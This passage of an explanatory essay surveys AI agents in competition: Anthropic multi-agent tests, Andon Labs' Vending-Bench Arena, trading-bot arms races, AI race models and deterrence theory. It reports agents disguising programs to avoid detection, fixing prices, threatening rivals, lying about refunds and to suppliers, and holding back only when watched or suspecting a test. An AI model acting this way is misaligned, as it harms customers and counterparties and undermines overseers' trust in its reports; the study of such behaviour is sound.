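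Geiger and Halfaker repeated the analysis later that year in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They found that in the overwhelming majority of cases, bots that reverted one another were doing routine, productive work. For example, a bot may update the old links to an article after an editor renames it. If another editor later restores the original name, a second bot changes the links back. The second bot has undone the first one's edit, but both did what their owners wanted and neither obstructed the other.

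A count of reverts measures how often work is undone, which isn't enough to establish that the bots had opposed goals. It also exaggerates the difference between bots and people, because a bot makes far more edits than a typical human editor. Anthropic's evidence of opposed goals is stronger, because its agents had incompatible assignments, wrote about defeating their rivals and disguised their programs to avoid detection. Routine maintenance wouldn't explain any of this.

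### When copies make the same choice

Agents can also do badly together without trying to harm one another. Copies of one model tend to act alike, even when they have a huge range of options. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time and asked them to build a game, 18 gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission." When researchers in another test asked each agent to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can translate its own source code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have talked to one another.

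Duplicate titles do little harm, but in a game of chicken it can be disastrous for both players to act alike. With the same payoffs as in the drivers' standoff, two players who randomise independently each hold firm one time in three, so they collide one time in nine and each has an expected payoff of 4/3. If the players are copies whose choices always match, they still hold firm one time in three, but always together. They therefore collide one time in three, and their expected payoff falls to zero.

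Matching choices could in principle help in a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents that are certain to act alike can only both cooperate or both defect, and they do better if they cooperate. When Anthropic had agents play repeated rounds and let them communicate, the agents all settled on the same strategy, but they all defected at the same time and greatly reduced their total reward. Each agent may have seen an advantage in defecting just before the others, which disappears if every copy picks the same round.

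The job-queue experiment had a similar result on a larger scale. The agents' programs requested a place 30 times a second. An agent that did this alone might have gained an advantage, but when all of them did it, they mostly interfered with one another. In the run with 2.4 million requests, the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

Agents can avoid such conflicts by dividing up the work. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend twelve hours building a fantasy game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 proposed code changes but completed few, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because the agents kept to their own files and hardly worked together. Only Sonnet 5 merged a high share of its changes while also doing substantial work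 on shared files. Dividing the work doesn't help when agents have incompatible goals for the same object, as they did with the backend.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on common rules, but warns that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on the model's willingness to cooperate. The company expects real-world agents to vary more than its copies did, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. But it still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation. If one model is popular enough, the same bad behavior could appear in thousands of unrelated agents on the same day.

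The agents also misjudged whom to trust. In the backend experiment, they mistook a conflicting assignment for malice. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent could detect the lies only by noticing contradictions, and nobody told it to look for them. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

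More suspicion would have helped in the scout test but made things worse in the backend test. Anthropic concludes that trust has to depend on circumstances. Human societies manage this partly through reputations and courts, but an agent typically has neither a reputation to lose nor a court to appeal to.

### Agreeing at the customer's expense

The pricing game in the same study shows that peace between agents isn't always good for other people. In this game, which economists call a Bertrand game, sellers of identical goods set their prices and buyers choose the cheapest. In Anthropic's version, every seller paid 10 for the product. If one charges 14, another can take its customers by charging 13.99, and sellers can keep undercutting each other until the price is close to 10.

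Each agent aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one of them said in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to help decide who would cover which part of the market. The agents soon agreed on price floors. Agents without such a channel matched each other's prices, but this is weaker evidence of collusion, because identical sellers in a fully competitive market would also charge the same price, close to cost. Any collusion among these agents would be harder for a regulator to prove, since there would be no messages to find.

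### Rival businesses in Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, studies competition over a much longer period. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The agent has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, keep the machine stocked and deal with complaints. Under its instructions, only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can trade and cooperate with one another, but each gets its own score.

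Customers in the Arena almost always pick the cheapest option, so price wars are common. Some agents have tried to escape them by forming cartels, in which competitors agree to keep prices high. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes an early case from 2026, in which Opus 4.6 and a rival fixed the price of bottled water at $3. When another competitor ran out of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 immediately raised its price for them by 75%.

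A cartel gives each member a reason to cheat. In a game in July, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 were all buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 (Reece 2026, quoting TechCrunch). When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Suppose customers want 300 bottles. If the three sellers split the sales evenly at $2.15, each earns $65. By charging a cent less, Sol could sell all 300 and earn $192. The other two can respond by cutting their prices, which ends the cartel.

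Some agents tried to hold their cartels together with threats. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 frequently threatened competitors with a price war if they dropped below the agreed price. It told one competitor that it and an ally had far larger reserves, so the competitor would run out of money first, and asked the competitor to restore its prices. This is compellence, and the threat is fairly credible if the claim about reserves is true. But a price war would also reduce the profits of the agent that started it, and customers would benefit.

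### Training, restraint and the newest models

Besides fixing prices, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview lied about paying refunds and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, according to Andon Labs. Anthropic blamed some of this behavior on its business and adversarial training, which it dropped for the next model, Opus 4.8. Andon Labs found no deception or attempts to gain power by Opus 4.8, but the model still joined cartels, though less often than its predecessors.

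Opus 4.8 was also worse than Opus 4.7 at running a shop. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and paid honest suppliers about twice as much. The missing training probably explains some of this, since practice against adversaries should make a model harder to cheat. But it doesn't explain the whole decline, because Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 did much better when it spent less effort on reasoning. Long reasoning may have filled its working memory and forced it to summarise and discard what it had learned.

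Andon Labs also looked at why Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down a cartel. The model's written reasoning seemed to reflect the risk of a penalty in the simulation more than ethical objections, whereas the earlier Sonnet 4.5 had written about honesty and integrity. This matters to owners because an agent that holds back only to avoid a penalty may stop doing so when no one appears to be watching.

Fable 5, which came out in June, was a partial step backwards. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games in which Fable 5 was the only model to propose a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, while GPT-5.5 always refused them. Fable 5 once wrote that price-fixing was unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to induce it.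 Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depended more on how easily someone could detect an action than on the harm it would do.

In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With samples this small, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, but its rate of price coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's after Andon Labs adjusted for this.

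Newer models have moved both toward and away from collusion. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 started or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times but decided against it each time. The table shows three rounds of the contest. The July balances come from TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, and the September figures are averages over four games.

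| Round in 2026 | Result | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 proposed every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 refused |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | Sol proposed a price floor and then undercut it |
| September | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 | None |

Collusion did not guarantee success. Fable 5 finished last in the round where it proposed all the cartels, and all three models in the September round ended with more than the July winner. But the models differed from round to round, so these results don't show that the September models earned more because they competed.

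Removing one form of misconduct evidently doesn't remove the others. Andon Labs found that all three September models lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 reduced the real prices by about a fifth and presented the result as what a previous distributor had charged. Grok 4.7 lied to its rivals as well. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, so an owner who relied on the good record of earlier versions would have been misled.

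It is also unclear how far behaviour in a simulation carries over to real business. The most recent Claude model to take the solo test, Fable 5.2, came twelfth in November. The Chinese AI outlet 新智元, which reported the result in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), writes that the model recognised the benchmark and recalled details from a paper about it. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and it mistook customer complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices.

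An agent's awareness that it is being tested can distort the results in either direction. Opus 4.8 sometimes treated the simulation as a reason to go ahead with a cartel, since no real customer would pay more. At other times it held back in case the simulation penalized collusion. The same problem affects experiments that put language models in charge of simulated nuclear crises or a simulated town.

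Andon Labs has since started a contest with real money, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI systems think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. The businesses shown on its page had sold very little, so these agents have had few customers to compete for so far. One business that offered funeral programmes at short notice had made two sales and lost $503, and another, Santa Picked Up, had made four and lost $177.

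## Arms races among many competitors

Agents can waste what they compete for without attacking one another, as they did when they flooded Anthropic's job queue. An arms race has the same structure. Each party puts resources into getting ahead, which gives the others a reason to put in more. States compete to build weapons, companies compete for customers, and bacteria evolve stronger toxins as their rivals' defences improve. If all parties increase their efforts equally, each one's chance of winning stays the same.

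### The Tullock contest

A simple model named after the economist Gordon Tullock predicts how much rivals will spend. As in a raffle, each party's chance of winning the prize is its share of total spending, and the losers don't get their money back. If the prize is worth *V*, party A spends *x* and the others together spend *Y*, A's expected gain is *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

One more unit of spending raises A's expected winnings by *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)², so A should keep spending until this equals 1. With *n* equal rivals who each spend *x*, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and the condition becomes *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*) = 1. Each rival therefore spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², and together they spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*. For a prize of 100, this gives:

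| Rivals | Each spends | All spend | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

As the number of rivals grows, each one spends less, but their total spending approaches the value of the prize. Ten rivals competing for a prize worth 100 spend 90 in total.

They would all do better by holding back. If two rivals each spent 1, each would still win half the time and could expect to gain 49 instead of 25. But if A knows that B will spend only 1, A does best by spending 9, which gives it a 90% chance of winning and an expected gain of 81. Like the players in a prisoner's dilemma, the rivals need some way to enforce restraint.

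The result also depends on how strongly spending affects the chance of winning. If that chance depends on the square of what each party spends, a small lead in spending matters more, and two rivals spend 50 each, which uses up the whole prize. If it depends on the square root, they spend only 12.5 each.

Rivals waste the most when they are evenly matched, and less as the gap between them grows. If B has to pay twice as much as A for the same effect, each spends 22.2 and A wins two times in three. Their total spending is 44.4, compared with 50 for equal rivals. If B has to pay nine times as much, each spends only 9.

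A cost of entry limits the number of rivals but may do little to reduce waste. If entry costs 5, a fourth rival joins because it can expect to gain 6.25 from the contest, while a fifth stays out because it could expect only 4. The four spend a total of 95, with 75 going to the contest and 20 to entry. If entry costs 20, only two rivals enter, but they still spend 90. The waste falls sharply only when entry costs slightly more than 25, because then a single party enters and has no rival to outspend.

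Spending isn't always a loss to society. If half of what companies spend on a research race produces knowledge that others can use, ten rivals who spend a total of 90 waste only 45. Some spending only transfers money, as when bidders pay an auctioneer.

### Trading bots that outbid one another

Autonomous trading programs, or bots, on blockchains offer a good test because the public record shows much of what they spend. A blockchain is a ledger maintained by many computers. Ethereum's can also run programs, including exchanges where people trade digital tokens. If one person offers a token for less than another will pay, the first bot to buy and resell it makes a profit. Each transaction carries a fee, and in Ethereum's early years the miners, who assembled transactions into blocks, generally put those with the highest fees first. Bots with rival owners therefore competed by offering higher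 fees.

In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) recorded nine months of these auctions. One, in November 2018, began after someone offered ten times the market price for an obscure token, probably by mistake. The trade was worth about $267, and two bots placed 85 bids for it in under 14 seconds. The winning bid came after five seconds and cost its owner about $5. The loser's transaction also went into the block, where it failed and cost about $1.50. Both bots kept bidding for several seconds after the winning bid, presumably because the result hadn't reached them yet. The last bid was 66 times the winning one, which would have made the fee higher than the value of the trade.

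The Tullock formula predicts that two equal rivals will spend half the prize, but these two spent less than 3% of it. Across about 139,000 trades, the winner kept a median of 65% of the revenue, though most of those trades had only one bidder and the figure excludes fees for failed attempts. Winners of contested auctions also kept most of the revenue on average, but in many of those auctions they kept almost nothing. Daian and colleagues suspect that the bots had learned to keep their bids low without explicit agreement, at the miners' expense.

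The researchers themselves also contributed to the race. After they published an early report on the bots in August 2017, most of the bots that later proved profitable entered the market. They then helped release a tool called GasToken, which let a bot bid a higher rate at the same real cost. Soon bots could hardly compete without it, so it no longer gave anyone an advantage.

### Spam on cheaper networks

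The fees in those auctions went to miners, so they were mostly a transfer. The waste became easier to see when trading moved to rollups, cheaper networks that process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum. Most rollups have no public list of pending transactions, so bots can't wait for an opportunity to appear and then bid for it. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, explains that they instead probe the exchanges continuously and that most of these attempts find nothing.

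*First-Spammed, First-Served* (Gogol, Schneider and Tessone, 2025) found that bots on rollups tended to send duplicate transactions rather than pay for priority. About 80% of the failed transactions it examined were attempted token swaps, and roughly half of these involved the same pair of currencies.

According to an earlier measurement cited in *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026), speculative bots consumed over half the computation on two large rollups, Base and Optimism, in the first quarter of 2025, while paying less than a quarter of the fees. Only 6–12% of the bots' attempts led to a trade.

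Adding capacity increased the bots' share of use on Base. An Ethereum upgrade in March 2024 cut rollups' costs, and Base then raised its capacity in steps. By June 2025, the bots' use of Base had grown 184-fold and everyone else's 11-fold. That month, Base cut its target capacity from 70 million to 50 million units per block. Over the next 30 days, the bots' use fell by 34% and other use by 24%. Wang and colleagues put the bots' share at 37% before the cut and 34% after it. The bots also burdened services that index blockchain data, several of which, including Etherscan, ended free access to their Base data because of the volume.

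Wang and colleagues explain the volume with a model in which anyone can send another attempt. Suppose a block contains an opportunity worth *r*, and *S* attempts land in random order around it. The first attempt after the opportunity captures it. The opportunity is equally likely to fall in any of *S* + 1 positions, and nobody captures it if it falls after every attempt. Each attempt therefore earns *r*/(*S* + 1) on average. If an attempt costs *c*, bots add attempts until the average profit is zero, at *S* = *r*/*c* − 1.

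If an opportunity is worth 100 and each attempt costs 2, the bots make 49 attempts and spend 98, nearly the whole prize, as in a Tullock contest with many rivals. If the network doubles the fee to 4, they make 24 attempts and spend 96. The bots are barely better off, but they use about half as much capacity, and the network collects nearly the same revenue.

This is the argument for a minimum fee, and Base began raising its own to reduce spam. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the bots' daily use fell by 28%, although other changes may have contributed. On Ethereum's main network, bots now bid instead in auctions run by the companies that assemble blocks, and most losing bids never reach the blockchain. The bots still compete for the same profits, but their failed attempts take up much less shared space.

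### Races for microseconds

On ordinary stock exchanges, trading firms race to react first to new information. Suppose a firm offers to sell a share for 100, and news then makes the share worth 101. The firm's program sends a message to cancel the offer while other firms' programs send orders to buy. The exchange handles these messages one at a time, in order of arrival. This makes the race extremely decisive, in the contest-theory sense that the first message to arrive wins everything, however small its lead.

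Ordinary market data include only completed trades and standing offers, so they omit traders who lose a race. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) obtained London Stock Exchange message records from 2015, which include failed attempts to buy or cancel. They found about one race per minute for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about half a price tick, the smallest step by which a price can change, but races made up about a fifth of trading volume.

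These races cost investors an estimated 0.005% of the value they trade, or roughly $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. This is the size of the prize, not what firms spend to win it. Six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses. In a Tullock contest, where spending more only raises the chance of winning, six equal rivals would spend five-sixths of the prize, or about $4.2 billion. But these firms aren't equal, and the fastest always wins a speed race. The $5 billion estimate leaves out rarer harms of fast trading, such as the flash crash of 2010.

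Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that follow the same share index. When the price of one moved, traders could profit until the other caught up. As traders got faster, the median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one stayed about the same. Each time a firm invested in speed, the next firm had to be even faster to compete.

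They proposed replacing continuous trading with auctions at fixed intervals. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them together at the single price where supply meets demand. In the example of the outdated offer, the seller would usually have time to cancel. A buyer who is one microsecond faster than the seller would benefit only if the news arrived in the last microsecond or so before the auction, about one time in 100,000. If the offer was still there, buyers in the same auction would have to compete for it on price. Their bids would push the price towards 101, so the seller would lose little.

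In an interval auction, executing all trades at a single price matters as much as the interval itself. Blockchains process transactions in batches, and when Daian and colleagues studied Ethereum, it produced a block about every 15 seconds. Trading bots still raced, because transactions within a block run one after another and the first takes the profit. Interval auctions make ordinary investors wait briefly, and exchanges that sell fast connections have little reason to adopt them.

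### Racing to the precipice

An arms race becomes dangerous, not just wasteful, when competitors gain speed by giving up safety, since a disaster may hurt everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an influential model of this for teams trying to create the first very powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others. The enmity *e* is 0 if teams don't care who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability matters much more to winning than reducing safety does.

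Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival raises its expected payoff by *se*. But the team also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster when it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. If that value is above 1, all teams choose full safety.

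The formulas for the other cases are longer. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, they give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous with more teams in every row. More information also raises the risk when there are two teams. With five teams, information raises the risk from 60% to 67%, but whether teams know everyone's capability or only their own makes almost no difference.

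When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The leading team takes just enough risk that the second-place team won't try to overtake it. If the leader is ahead by Δ and the enmity between teams is *e*, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely safe. Reducing enmity also lowers the risk. With two teams and public information, the risk drops from 42% to 23% if *e* falls to 0.5.

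Both of the model's main results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *µ* = 10 and full enmity, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little. With *µ* and *e* both at 0.5, two teams face a 67% risk if capabilities are public and 78% if they are private.

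### When information helps

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, argue that the danger of information depends on an unrealistic assumption. In Armstrong's model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead, so a team can go from certain defeat to certain victory by cutting safety slightly. Because real research involves luck, they add a decisiveness parameter *m*, which sets how much a lead improves the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52.5% chance if *m* is 1 and over 99% if *m* is 50.

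When a lead in capability does little to determine who wins, cutting corners on safety gains so little that both sides choose full safety. As leads become more decisive, the race is at first most dangerous when information about capabilities is private. Public information becomes the most dangerous case only when small leads nearly decide the race. When capabilities are public, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, and rivals who learn that they are close compete harder. Luck weakens the effect on close rivals.

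The race for the atomic bomb shows how ignorance of a rival's progress can increase risk. American physicists worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere, but they also feared that Germany was close to a bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's carelessness can cause one too, each side benefits less from its own caution, and the risk rises. They warn readers not to trust any one model too much, including theirs.

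There is little direct evidence about how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a repeated game. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps, but each unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The results did not support the researchers' predictions that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, or that a player's attitude to risk would matter.

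In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next move. When a player was level with the rival and had just chosen safety, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by over 80%. Players also tended to take more risks when they were behind, but this result was weaker and depended on which other factors were included in the analysis. If it holds up outside the laboratory, telling a laggard how far behind it is could make it more reckless, whereas in Emery-Xu's model a large gap calms the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rivalry between states, suggests that a laggard's behavior also depends on how hostile it is. In that model, a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

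### Fewer labs, shared findings or a common pace

The models' results are more consistent on the number of competitors than on information. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects reaching the goal to do more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out will suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. Limiting resources can backfire when there are few firms, because a firm with more resources can put more into both safety and speed.

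Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the rush comes from the prize itself. In the model, a lab accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the accumulated hazard by enough. (For small values, a hazard of 0.01 is about a 1% chance of catastrophe.) If a common rule binds three labs, they accept a delay that reduces the hazard by at least 0.0025, which equals the monthly loss from waiting. A lab that chooses alone counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, so it needs three times the reduction, or 0.0075, to offset the same loss. The chance of taking the prize from its rivals adds another 0.075, which raises the required reduction to about 0.083.

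In this model, three racing labs pass through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance. The chance is 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that labs would race at that speed. The effect of adding labs also depends on the assumption that they share a fixed total hazard. If each new lab brings its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as more join, although the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for up to five labs.

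Openness has a very different effect here than in Armstrong's model, where teams learn how strong their rivals are but can't use their rivals' work, so a close race stays close and tempting. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan shows that they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read what they publish.

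Safety rules alone may achieve less than they seem to. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to raise its safety effort from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. But the labs respond by racing faster, which undoes part of the benefit.

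The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms could do this without a government to enforce it. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, which is slower than the fastest a firm can develop AI. Both firms are safe as long as the leading firm does not get ahead of safety research. If it does, they risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

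Suppose that safety advances at half a racing firm's speed, that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and that its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If both firms race instead of pacing themselves to match safety, each firm's profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. When the hazard from racing is below 0.5, the extra growth is worth the danger, and the firms can't sustain permanent pacing. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, 0.5 × 2 = 1, because its own progress slows while its rival's doesn't. When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, pacing together and racing together are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt, though both firms would prefer to pace. Above 1, racing regardless of the danger is no longer an equilibrium.

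In the middle range, each firm can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if the other speeds up, but this works only if it notices the change in time. AI companies keep their newest models private for a while, and Fudenberg and Koh show that a longer delay before release lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds. If the hazard never gets high enough to make racing unattractive by itself, pacing breaks down once the delay passes a certain length. Information about a rival's progress makes the race safer here because the firms can react to it, unlike Armstrong's teams, who choose their safety only once. But the threat to race also endangers the firm that makes it, so some strategists propose that states threaten to sabotage rival AI projects instead.

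## How a threat deters, and how language models handle threats

A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project works only if the rival expects to lose more from the sabotage than it would gain by racing ahead. The same condition applies to any deterrence by punishment. If an attacker expects to gain *G* from an attack and to lose *L* if the target retaliates, and puts the chance of retaliation at *p*, the threat deters when *pL* > *G*.

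Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an attack, retaliation would inflict a loss of 40, and the chance of retaliation is 50%. The attacker expects to gain 10 and lose 20, so it does better not to attack. Any chance of retaliation above 10/40, or 25%, is enough to deter it, so the defender doesn't have to be certain to retaliate. At 20%, the expected loss is 8, so attacking is worthwhile. If retaliation would inflict a loss of 400, a chance just above 2.5% would deter, which helps explain how nuclear weapons can deter even when their use is hard to imagine.

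Defences help by reducing the gain. If better access controls make the attack fail half the time, its expected gain falls to 5, and the chance of retaliation needed to deter it falls to 12.5%.

Whether a threat deters depends on the attacker's own estimate of the chance of retaliation. If the attacker puts that chance at 10%, a defender gains no extra safety from being certain to retaliate. Deterrence also requires that the defender can tell who attacked, and that the punishment falls on someone who minds it, which may not be so when the attacker is a software agent.

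### Credibility

Once an attack has happened, retaliation may only add to the defender's losses. Suppose it would add 15 to those losses and recover nothing. A defender that considers only this attack will not retaliate. An attacker that foresees this puts the chance of retaliation at zero, so the threat fails no matter how much damage the defender could do.

Schelling's theory of threats centres on this problem. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises him as holding that credibility depends on communicating resolve and restricting one's own future options, as well as on material strength. Concern for reputation can give a defender a reason to retaliate. If retaliating means losing 15 but prevents two later attacks that would each cause the defender a loss of 10, it is worth doing even though it can't undo the first attack.

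A party can also benefit from seeming reckless, since a rival can't rely on it to weigh its losses before acting. Strategists call this the rationality of irrationality. But a reputation for recklessness also makes a party's promises harder to believe, and deterrence requires rivals to believe both its threats and its promises.

### Assurance

Schelling pointed out that a threat to shoot anyone who takes another step must come with a promise not to shoot them if they stop. Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. If *q* is the chance that the attacker will suffer the same punishment even if it does not attack, then attacking raises its risk of punishment by only *p* − *q*, and deterrence requires (*p* − *q*)*L* > *G*.

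With a gain of 10, a loss of 40 and a 50% chance of retaliation (*p*), deterrence works only if *q* is below 25%. If *q* is 30%, holding back reduces the attacker's expected loss by 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than the gain of 10 from attacking. Becoming more menacing doesn't help the defender if it raises *p* to 80% and *q* to 60%, because the difference is still 20 points and the attacker still does better by attacking.

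Assurance is especially hard when one side is about to become much stronger. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States might persuade rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One method is to give itself a reason to hold back, for example by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Suppose a state would lose 20 points by breaking the promise and gain 10 by abusing its new power. Rivals could then believe the promise. But if powerful AI raises the gain to 100, an aggressive state could make the same promise and break it once it had the advantage, so rivals learn very little from the promise.

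Intentions can also change. Even if a rival trusts the current leaders, their successors may want something else, and so may the same leaders once they have overwhelming power. Voters may not punish a government for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if their country benefits. The same problem arises with software agents, because an owner can replace a model that has earned a rival's trust with one that has not.

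The alternative in *Demonstrating Restraint* is a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes the abuse difficult or impossible instead of just less attractive. Many of the stronger mechanisms in the paper depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. But a rival may not need complete reassurance. It may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will be the one to gain that advantage, or that the United States would use it to destroy others. If a rival gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the previous ones were true, it would see a 12.5% chance of the worst outcome. Assurances that halved only the last probability would lower the overall chance to about 6%, which might be low enough to make a preventive war unattractive.

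### Defensive moves that look like aggression

A party that wants only to protect itself may frighten others by doing so. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. For example, a watchdog program that an agent installs to guard its own jobs may also be able to kill other agents' jobs. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis described how leaders misread their rivals' intentions, so that hostility can spiral even when neither side initially wanted to attack.

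If A underestimates how often a peaceful B would arm out of fear, it will overestimate the chance that B is planning an attack. Suppose A puts that chance at 20%, and B then starts to arm. B would certainly arm if it were planning an attack, and would arm half the time if it were peaceful but frightened. The chance that B is planning an attack is now 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 33%. But if A assumes that a peaceful B would arm only 10% of the time, it puts the chance at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.08), or 71%.

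In the stag hunt described earlier, A should stand down only if B is more than 50% likely to do the same. If a peaceful B would stand down and an aggressive one wouldn't, A stands down when it understands B's fear and stays on guard when it overlooks that fear. B then has to interpret A's decision and can make the same mistake by overlooking A's fear.

A defender often doesn't know whether its rival is an aggressor or is frightened. A mild response to an aggressor lowers *p* and invites attack, but a harsh response to a frightened rival raises *q* and gives it a reason to strike first.

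### A simulated nuclear crisis

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, built a simulation to see how language models handle such problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had the better nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army. Each pair of models played each other six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

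On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast the rival's next move. It then chose a signal stating what it intended to do and an action to take. The two didn't have to match, so a model could bluff. Both sides chose at the same time and saw each other's signals and actions only afterwards.

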